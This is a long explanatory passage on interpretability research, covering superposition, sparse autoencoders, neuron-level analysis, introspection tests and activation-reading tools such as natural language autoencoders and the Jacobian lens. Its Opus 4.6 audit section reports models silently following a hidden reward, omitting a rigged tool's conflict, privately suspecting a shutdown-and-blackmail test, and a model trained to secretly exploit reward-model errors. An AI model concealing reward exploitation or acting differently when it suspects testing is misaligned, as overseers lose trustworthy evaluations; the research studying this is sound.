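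A good test of a map would be to move one city and see whether everything that depends on its position changes too. If an edit gave Lisbon the coordinates of Helsinki, a model that used its map should place Lisbon north of Rome and a short trip from Stockholm, and predict snow there in January. Chen and colleagues' edit of Tokyo was a small test of this kind, and it did not even change the country in which the model placed the city.

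## Finding a network's concepts without choosing them in advance

Probes and most edits require a researcher to name a property before looking for it. For example, a researcher who moves a city on a model's internal map must already suspect that the model has one. The network may also divide things up differently than the researcher expects, as Othello-GPT did by representing pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Elman's cluster trees needed no labels in advance, but they grouped whole activations and so could not separate the several things that one activation may carry.

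An obvious way to find a network's concepts without choosing them in advance is to examine its neurons one at a time, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

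### Three colours in two dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because networks are short of room. A network that tracks more properties than a layer has dimensions can't give each property its own neuron, or even its own perpendicular direction. It can give them directions that overlap a little. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with a layer of two neurons that has to store the amounts of red, green and blue. They place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

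- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue: (−0.5, −0.87)

Both neurons are polysemantic, since the activity of each depends on at least two colours. The activation is the sum of the directions that are switched on, and its dot product with a direction gives the reading for that colour. Switching on red gives a reading of 1 for red, but also −0.5 for green and −0.5 for blue. These false readings are known as interference. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0, removes them:

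| Switched on | Red | Green | Blue | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two colours on, the correct two can still be read off, at half strength. With all three on, the activation is (0, 0), the same as with none on, so white can't be distinguished from black. Superposition therefore works only when the properties are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Many properties of text seem to be sparse; for example, few sentences mention both uranium and rainstorms.

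More dimensions help a great deal. For n directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two can't be smaller than

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For three directions in two dimensions this is 0.5, so spacing them 120 degrees apart is the best possible arrangement. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions it is only 0.03. Some overlaps in larger arrangements are positive, and a ReLU doesn't remove those, so the network must also subtract a small threshold from every reading. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that if the directions are evenly spread, this readout correctly identifies any combination of active properties, as long as the number active stays below a limit that grows with √d. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks on sparse artificial data, and the networks learned similar arrangements.

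However, a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a network uses superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two properties, with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both neurons respond to both properties, but the directions are perpendicular, so the properties don't interfere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that polysemantic neurons also arise in networks with capacity to spare. Nobody has measured how much of a trained model's polysemanticity is due to each cause.

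### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores properties as overlapping directions and few are active at once, it may be possible to recover the directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that attempts this. It turns each activation x into a long list z, most of whose entries are 0, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

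Each entry of z is called a latent, and the matching column of the matrix D is that latent's direction in the model's activation space. Together the columns form a dictionary, which usually has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Training adjusts E, D, b and c on a very large number of activations to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total activity of the k latents, which pushes most of them to 0, and λ sets the balance between the two. The columns of D usually have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging D. Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a person or a language model describes each latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

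The 2023 study applied this to the one-layer model's 512 neurons and found thousands of latents, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. A rater scored neurons and latents out of 14 on how well a hypothesis explained them. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form a hypothesis about it.

In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. The researchers trained three autoencoders, the largest with about 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. One latent activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. It also activated on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from activations on text. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered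 that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

The photographs are the more informative result, because they show that the direction doesn't just detect certain words. The edit's effect fits the description, but the edit has the usual weakness of steering, and ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range. The success of dictionaries doesn't prove superposition either. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, dictionaries can recover interpretable directions even when there is no superposition.

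### What the loss rewards

A sparse autoencoder is meant to find a network's concepts. It is trained to reconstruct the network's activations accurately with little activity in its own features. Because the loss doesn't measure whether the network uses the directions found, it can be low even when the network doesn't use them.

In the colour example, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) when red and green are both on. To rebuild it from the three original directions, an autoencoder must set red and green to 1 each, which adds 2λ to the loss. If it has a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), it can rebuild the same activation with one latent at 1, which adds only λ. Adding a latent for yellow therefore lowers the loss, even if the network does not use yellow as such.

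Something similar may happen in practice. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Leask and colleagues trained a smaller autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The smaller autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four of its own for each. Many of the supposed units therefore seem to be combinations.

Splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. This could reveal finer distinctions in the network, but splitting can also lower the loss when there are none. Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated data from two clusters in 100 dimensions and found that a random dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. They also returned to GPT-2's handling of sentences with two names, where their 2023 study had found a single direction for the position of the repeated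 name. The autoencoder spread the names' position over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no evident theme.

Absorption is harder to notice because the latent still seems to represent a single concept. The word "short" always begins with S, so if one latent represents "begins with S" and another represents "short", both must be active at that word. The autoencoder can reduce activity without worsening the reconstruction by adding the direction for S to the direction for "short" and leaving the first latent inactive. Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. A latent that otherwise detected words beginning with S did not respond to "short". Switching off the latent for "short" lowered the model's score for the correct first letter by more than 6 relative to the average wrong letter, while switching off any other latent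 changed it by less than 0.5. Someone relying only on the first latent's description would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't represent the S in "short".

The reconstruction term is also a problem because it rewards a dictionary for capturing the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not those directions affect the model's output. Braun and colleagues found that the direction with the greatest variance at one place in a model had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary dictionary used 593 latents to represent this direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

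### Different runs, random networks and random directions

If a dictionary lists a network's concepts, training the dictionary again from a different random start should produce the same list. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the latents in a 3,072-latent dictionary had a close match in a second run. But in 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, and found that only about 30% of the latents appeared in both. Studies measure matches differently, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

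Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Those that don't reappear mostly respond to rare surface forms, and different runs often divide the same small subspace into different directions. This suggests that a subspace can be a property of the network even when the individual directions in it depend on the run.

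Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) replaced a transformer's weights with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. Automatic tests rated the latents about as interpretable as those from a trained model. As with probes on untrained networks, the likely reason is that the activations still identify the words, and a latent that detects one word is easy to describe. A good description is therefore no evidence that the network learned the concept, though latents from trained models may still be meaningful.

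The other control uses a trained network and a random dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) fixed the directions in D at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. In one comparison, this dictionary explained 27% of the variance in the activations, against 81% for a normal one. Yet a single latent detected a named concept almost as well (0.71 against 0.77), and scores for editing the model were also close (0.49 against 0.53). As Shi and colleagues note, Makelov's group found a clearer difference when they used latents to control GPT-2 on a specific task. Many common scores therefore differ little between a learned dictionary and a random one, although some tests show a clear difference.

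In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated individual coordinates of BERT. They found a pattern for 80% of the coordinates and 82% of random directions, but only 14% of random sets of sentences. Sentences that lie far along any direction tend to resemble each other, whether or not the model uses that direction.

### Simple methods that did better

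In 2025 several groups tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice. On AxBench, the steering benchmark, the direction between two class averages did better than sparse autoencoders at both detecting and steering a concept. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 datasets and found that using latents gave no consistent advantage. A Google DeepMind team found that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on latents, and it gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Later that year, Arad and colleagues reported much better steering when they chose latents for their effect on the output instead of for the inputs that activate them.

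These comparisons are a little unfair to autoencoders, which are meant to discover concepts. The probes and averages used labelled examples of a concept that a researcher had picked in advance. An autoencoder might find the network's own concepts and still do badly if those concepts differ from the researcher's. But this defence makes the method harder to test, and it is little reassurance to anyone who needs to find a particular concept.

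Some properties may not have a single direction. A language model can arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. A sparse autoencoder tends to cover such a curve with many latents, each active on one stretch of it, so a description of one latent misses the overall shape. Finding the shape also doesn't show that the model can answer questions about days correctly. GPT-2 has a clear circle but answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly.

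A direction also doesn't necessarily stand for the same thing at every strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector to produce four different behaviours depending on how much of it he added. He also found pairs of vectors that each produced one behaviour but together produced an unrelated third. To the possible objection that such vectors never occur in normal use, Hewitt replies that there is no better reason to call class averages and autoencoder directions natural, and he invites critics to define what they mean.

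### The return to neurons

Neurons have one advantage over learned directions, since the network's own structure defines them. Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would change no output (leaving aside some rescaling), so the individual numbers in the stream have no special status. Neurons inside a feed-forward layer do, because a non-linear function acts on each one separately.

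*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as autoencoder latents do. About 100 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement. An intermediate approach, in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026), groups neurons that are active together. These groups steered models better than sparse autoencoders or differences between average activations did.

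The broadest challenge came in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped gather some of that evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable. Cammarata changed the network's design to help deep layers learn, then retrained it at the same size on the same data, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. This held across versions that differed 300-fold in size. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. Superposition predicts the opposite, because a smaller network should have to share its neurons more.

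Cammarata's estimate for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's job broadens during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the string "iy".

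Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on thresholds, such as how weak an activation must be before it stops counting. Allowing for offshoots also makes the claim harder to refute, because people who know that two things share a neuron can often think of a connection between them. The experiment with random directions in BERT suggests this.

A description that predicts a neuron's behaviour is better evidence. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks called experts. They made three main measurements:

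- **Sparsity.** They set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to 0 for each token. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.
- **Detection.** A language model that had read a neuron's description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** They switched a neuron off and then put back activations guessed from its description. In the neuron's high range, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

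Research agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The detection test is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. Passages about other American states would be a harder test of a "Colorado" neuron. The simulation test is harder to pass because it requires the right activation strength at each token and measures the effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. One Colorado neuron, for instance, also responds to tornadoes in rare cases.

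Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view the same month in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so they interpreted those vectors and checked the results by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

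The 1% figure may be only weak evidence against superposition, because properties that share neurons are expected to be ones that rarely occur together. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained tools, but that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

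### Replies and a possible compromise

Critics quickly questioned how far the Goodfire results extend. In the post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked whether the descriptions also hold for gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. These cases matter because a major purpose of interpretability is to understand unexpected behaviour.

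Another reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by inneratom-ai (2026), extended the sparsity measurement to 23 open models. It counted the neurons each model needed per token, with the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. For the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the share rises from 7.8% to 12% of active neurons when the count includes an expert that processes every token. These results show that a complete account of one token in a large model would be very long even if every neuron had a clear function, but they don't show that single neurons mix unrelated things.

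Older evidence also counts against neurons as the basic unit. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in the image classifier AlexNet. Explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier to understand. Cammarata might answer that AlexNet, from 2012, has the same kind of design problems as the original InceptionV1.

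Researchers who still rely on superposition often have the residual stream in mind. In August 2026, before Cammarata's essay, Turner, Wu and Batson argued in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even with a perfect list of a transformer's features, some features would appear to be connected although the connection does nothing useful. This happens because the features have to communicate through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep them all apart.

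Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, combines the two positions. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons of a well-trained model. Two of her reasons are that interference everywhere would create too much noise and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.

The arithmetic supports her claim about the residual stream. GPT-2 has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so 36,864 neurons write to a stream of 768 numbers. Their output vectors can't all be perpendicular, even if each neuron represents only one concept. Cammarata could therefore be right about neurons, and the network could still have superposition, though the overlap matters only if later layers need to tell the outputs apart.

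### Which states would be the vehicles

If neurons are the vehicles, it is simpler to test whether the network uses them, because a researcher can switch a neuron off, or set it to a value it takes on other inputs, without first training a probe, a rotation or a dictionary that might itself contribute to the result. If the vehicles are directions in the residual stream, a researcher needs a method to find them, and the method's objective may affect which directions it finds, as it did with yellow. A network could also have both kinds. Mallory's argument for several vehicles and formats allows for a neuron that computes a property and a direction that carries it onward.

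Choosing what in a network carries a representation doesn't settle what it represents. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the residual stream in two unrelated settings. In one, the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in the other it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates this neuron didn't mention John. The neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs but has a single function when judged by its output.

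The frog's fly detector raised the same difficulty. Neander based content on what a detector has the function of responding to, which for this neuron would be an odd pair of subjects. Millikan based it on what uses the state, and later layers seem to use this neuron's activity to produce a name. On her approach, the content would be something like "the next word is John", which is about the text rather than the program or the man. If the model represents the difference between those two, other neurons must represent it, and a researcher could look for them by comparing which neurons are active in the two settings.

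## Reading the internal states of deployed models in words

Finding a neuron like the one for "John" still leaves the researcher to work out what it represents, and a large model has far too many neurons and activations for people to interpret one at a time. Since 2025, researchers at Anthropic have tried to get descriptions in words of what these neurons and activations represent, mostly from Claude models that the company had released or was about to release. Such a description can mislead because the activation misrepresents the world, which is the error Harding's misrepresentation criterion concerns, or because the words misdescribe the activation.

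### Asking the model itself

When asked what it is thinking about, a model trained on human writing can give a plausible answer that has nothing to do with its activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; experiments first published in 2025) tested such answers against a known state by adding the vector for a concept such as "oceans" to a model's activations and asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed it and named the right concept on about 20% of trials, according to *Introspection or entropy?*, a post that re-examines the result in open models.

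A 20% success rate would mean little if models also reported injected thoughts when none had been injected. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false positives across a range of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was in its trained role of assistant, so the researchers think the ability comes mainly from post-training.

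Noticing the injection is better evidence of detection than naming the concept, because adding a vector for oceans is a form of steering and could make a model write "oceans" without the model having detected anything. Researchers repeated the experiment on large open models and found that the models could detect something unusual even when they could not reliably name the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

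Models also fail to report information in their activations. In *Latent Introspection*, a model wrote that no concept had been injected, although its residual stream showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by 0.6%. Across nine concepts, the mutual information between the injected concept and the recovered one rose from 0.62 to 1.05 bits. If the nine were equally common, perfect identification would take log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, so 1.05 bits is about a third of the maximum.

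Training can improve such reports. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) taught a 7-billion-parameter model to report injected concepts, and the model then correctly reported "volcano", a concept not included in that training.

In all these experiments, the planted state carries information because the researcher put it there. A correct report shows that the model used that state, at least for reporting, but doesn't show that models can report states that arise without intervention. It is also unclear what would make an "oceans" vector correct or incorrect in an unrelated conversation, so the misrepresentation criterion hardly applies.

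### Natural language autoencoders

Instead of relying on a model's untrained ability to report on itself, one can train a copy of the model to describe activations. The problem is how to mark its answers. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, check it indirectly, by asking whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description alone:

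1. The *activation verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt in which one activation from the target model takes the place of a word's embedding. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The *activation reconstructor* reads the description, without seeing the activation, and outputs a vector.
3. Training adjusts both modules to bring that vector closer to the original activation.

If h is the activation and ĥ the reconstruction, the loss is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². This is the first term of a sparse autoencoder's loss, with a paragraph of text in place of the list of latents. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement because its output is sampled words. It writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more probable.

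The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. Unmodified copies of the target model wrote nonsense at first because they had never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then fine-tuned both modules on the results. They admit that this prompt is leading and gives the descriptions biases they have not studied carefully. A penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned starting point helps keep the text readable.

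They score reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, and the scale is the same as for R². The first stage of training typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the description fails to convey 30% of the variation.

### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

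The two modules could have learned a private code, in which odd word choices carry information that the reconstructor uses but no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the text's ordinary meaning.

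They also tested whether the descriptions contain facts that the activations ought to carry, such as a user's occupation when the conversation reveals it. Scores on five such tests improved during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the system for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. These tests are good evidence for the information criterion because the verbalizer is never given the text, so when it gets a fact right more often than chance, the fact must have come through the activation.

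But the descriptions also contain many false statements, and the rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. The researchers ran the system for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Haiku 4.5 check each claim the descriptions made about the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject.

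Reconstruction alone may not remove such errors. If an activation encodes "Korean court history" and the description names the wrong king, the name still helps the reconstructor recover the country and period. Consistent with this, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim on the right subject did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Both differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Repetition is a more practical guide, because claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

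All these checks concern statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the text. People most want to rely on descriptions of what the model believes or intends, but there is nothing to compare those descriptions with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their findings on false claims don't cover such descriptions.

Researchers can also check a description by editing it. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model wrote the second line. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two resulting vectors. About half the time, the second line then ended as the edit implied. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction had no such effect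 on Opus 4.6, but it did on Haiku 3.5 at another layer.

A second edit is more convincing because it did not contain the answer. Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random vector. This meets the use criterion for that state, but the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

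### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation where the model answered in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and later found such examples.

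This may be the study's clearest candidate for misrepresentation. If the activations represented the user as a Russian speaker and the user was not one, the model acted on a false representation. Harding's test would be to correct that representation and see whether the model went back to English. The evidence for the description came from the training data instead, and it is strong because the researchers predicted something they had not yet seen.

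In another case, someone had rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and an independent analysis of which latents influenced the answer supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only where the model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

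The best-known finding concerns safety tests. In one Anthropic test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and never questioned the scenario in its written reasoning. However, one description of its internal state read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure unspoken awareness of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if a grading model judged that any of the descriptions showed such awareness. This method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never said that it was being tested.

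The measure is very sensitive to small errors because a single flagged description out of 50 is enough to flag a response. A grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5% of responses by mistake. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail evaluation as a whole, it detected less awareness than the model put into words, apparently because the sampled tokens were seldom near the relevant passage. The researchers recommend using the figures only for comparisons.

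They checked the measure by changing how likely the model was to suspect a test. Steering towards a vector for "this is a test" raised the score on all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to sound like real requests lowered the score or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

These results don't quite rule out that the verbalizer, rather than the target model, is drawing the conclusion. The verbalizer began as a copy of Opus 4.6 and can recognize typical benchmark questions. Given an activation that encodes only "difficult multiple-choice chemistry question", it might add the name of a benchmark that fits. A more natural prompt would then lower the score even if the target model had never represented the prompt as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer is less prone to such inferences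 because it receives one activation and not the whole conversation, but they agree that it could in principle describe something the activation doesn't encode. Models trained to answer specific questions about activations have the same problem, and a leading question gives them more material for a made-up answer.

A similar doubt applies to their test on a model with a planted motive. Anthropic researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then taught it to exploit those errors secretly. An AI agent with the new tool could trace the behaviour to this cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the same altered model, so its weights also contained information about the fictitious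 study. Which of the two supplied the information doesn't matter for an audit, but it does for establishing what an activation represents.

### The Jacobian lens

Reading activations without a second model to describe them leaves less room for invented content. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues used a fixed linear map, which they call the Jacobian lens, to turn activations into a ranked list of words instead of a paragraph. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much a small change to each number in an earlier activation changes each number in the model's final vectors.

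For a layer ℓ, they computed this table for the effect of the activation at one token t on the final vector at that token and every later one, t′, and averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Applying J to an activation h, and then the model's usual last step W, which turns a final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, gives the readout:

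scores = W · J · h

(leaving out some rescaling). An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly, as if J changed nothing. That works in the last layers but becomes unreliable in earlier ones, where the model arranges information differently.

The average matters because a state can influence different words in different contexts. In an invented example, a nudge along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in each of 100 passages. In one of those passages, a question about the number of legs, it also raises the score of "eight" by 0.9. Averaged over all 100 passages, the effect is 0.3 on "spider" and only 0.009 on "eight". The lens therefore labels the direction "spider", the word it generally makes the model more likely to output.

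In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers and the next output word in the last few. In between, it often gives words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Opus 4.5 was given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens ranked 21 first at one depth, 42 first at a later one and 49 first near the end, matching the order of the calculation.

### A small part of the activation does most of the work

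Each word in the vocabulary has a lens vector, the direction that most directly raises that word's score. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 of these vectors are typically active at once. They use the term J-space for the set of activations that can be built from so few vectors. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations. To find out what it does, they measured how much of each of two words' vectors an activation contained, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

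Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When researchers swapped the model's internal vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered "6". Across 50 such questions, each with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching answer in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than direct swaps of the answers, which suggests that they didn't work simply because the vector for a concept like "ant" already contained some of the answer "6".

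They also built vectors for concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations, and split each into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The table shows how often exchanging each part succeeded in Sonnet 4.5:

| Task | Lens vectors | Part inside the J-space | Part outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item you are thinking of | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| Answer a question with an unspoken step | 60% | 61% | 28% |

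The result in the first row is partly true by construction, because the researchers defined lens vectors by their effect on words. The second row is more informative because the model never writes the intermediate word. The part inside the J-space made up only about 10% to 15% of those vectors' variance. When the researchers also prevented the outside part from changing the J-space later, the outside part's success rate fell from 28% to 6%.

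These experiments come closer than the earlier edit of Tokyo's position to showing that a model uses one state for many purposes. A single edit exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 exchanges succeeded, and 101 did at double strength. Exchanges succeeded most often for countries and least often for numbers.

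The lens also shows that a model can use information in one task but not in another, even when the information is present in both. Sonnet 4.5 was given passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task was. When researchers exchanged the representation of "Spanish" for that of "French", the model identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in its language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it, so for these two tasks it must have been using other information about the language that the exchange did not affect.

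An empty readout is poor evidence that a model lacks a concept. When Sonnet 4.5 was continuing a text with lines of uniform length, no numbers appeared in the lens, although the model broke its lines at about the right place. The numbers appeared once the model had to state the length of a line.

For the states that the lens does find, this is some of the best evidence from any large model that the use criterion is met. The exchanges also create false states that lead to matching mistakes, as the edits to Othello-GPT's board did. The evidence again lacks a case where correcting a state repairs a mistake that the model made by itself, such as a wrong answer caused by a wrong intermediate word.

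### What reviewers made of the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the global workspace described by a theory in neuroscience, in which the brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts these contents with the processing that controls posture and breathing. The comparison with the brain concerns function, and the researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences. They also note that a transformer has no equivalent of the recurrent loops that the theory describes in the brain.

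Anthropic invited outside comments, which appeared with the study (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discuss whether Claude has a conscious workspace, and Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the findings on an open-weight model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens is clearly finding something significant, whether or not it resembles a global workspace, but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after seeing the results. *J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports a negative result, but GPT-2 is far smaller than the Claude models, so the method could fail on it and still work on them.

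The lens is limited because each of its vectors belongs to a single token, and many concepts take several. It also averages over positions in the text, some of which contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an October refinement called the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also computes the Jacobians differently, using a method from another variant, the R-lens, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor, though they describe the work as preliminary.

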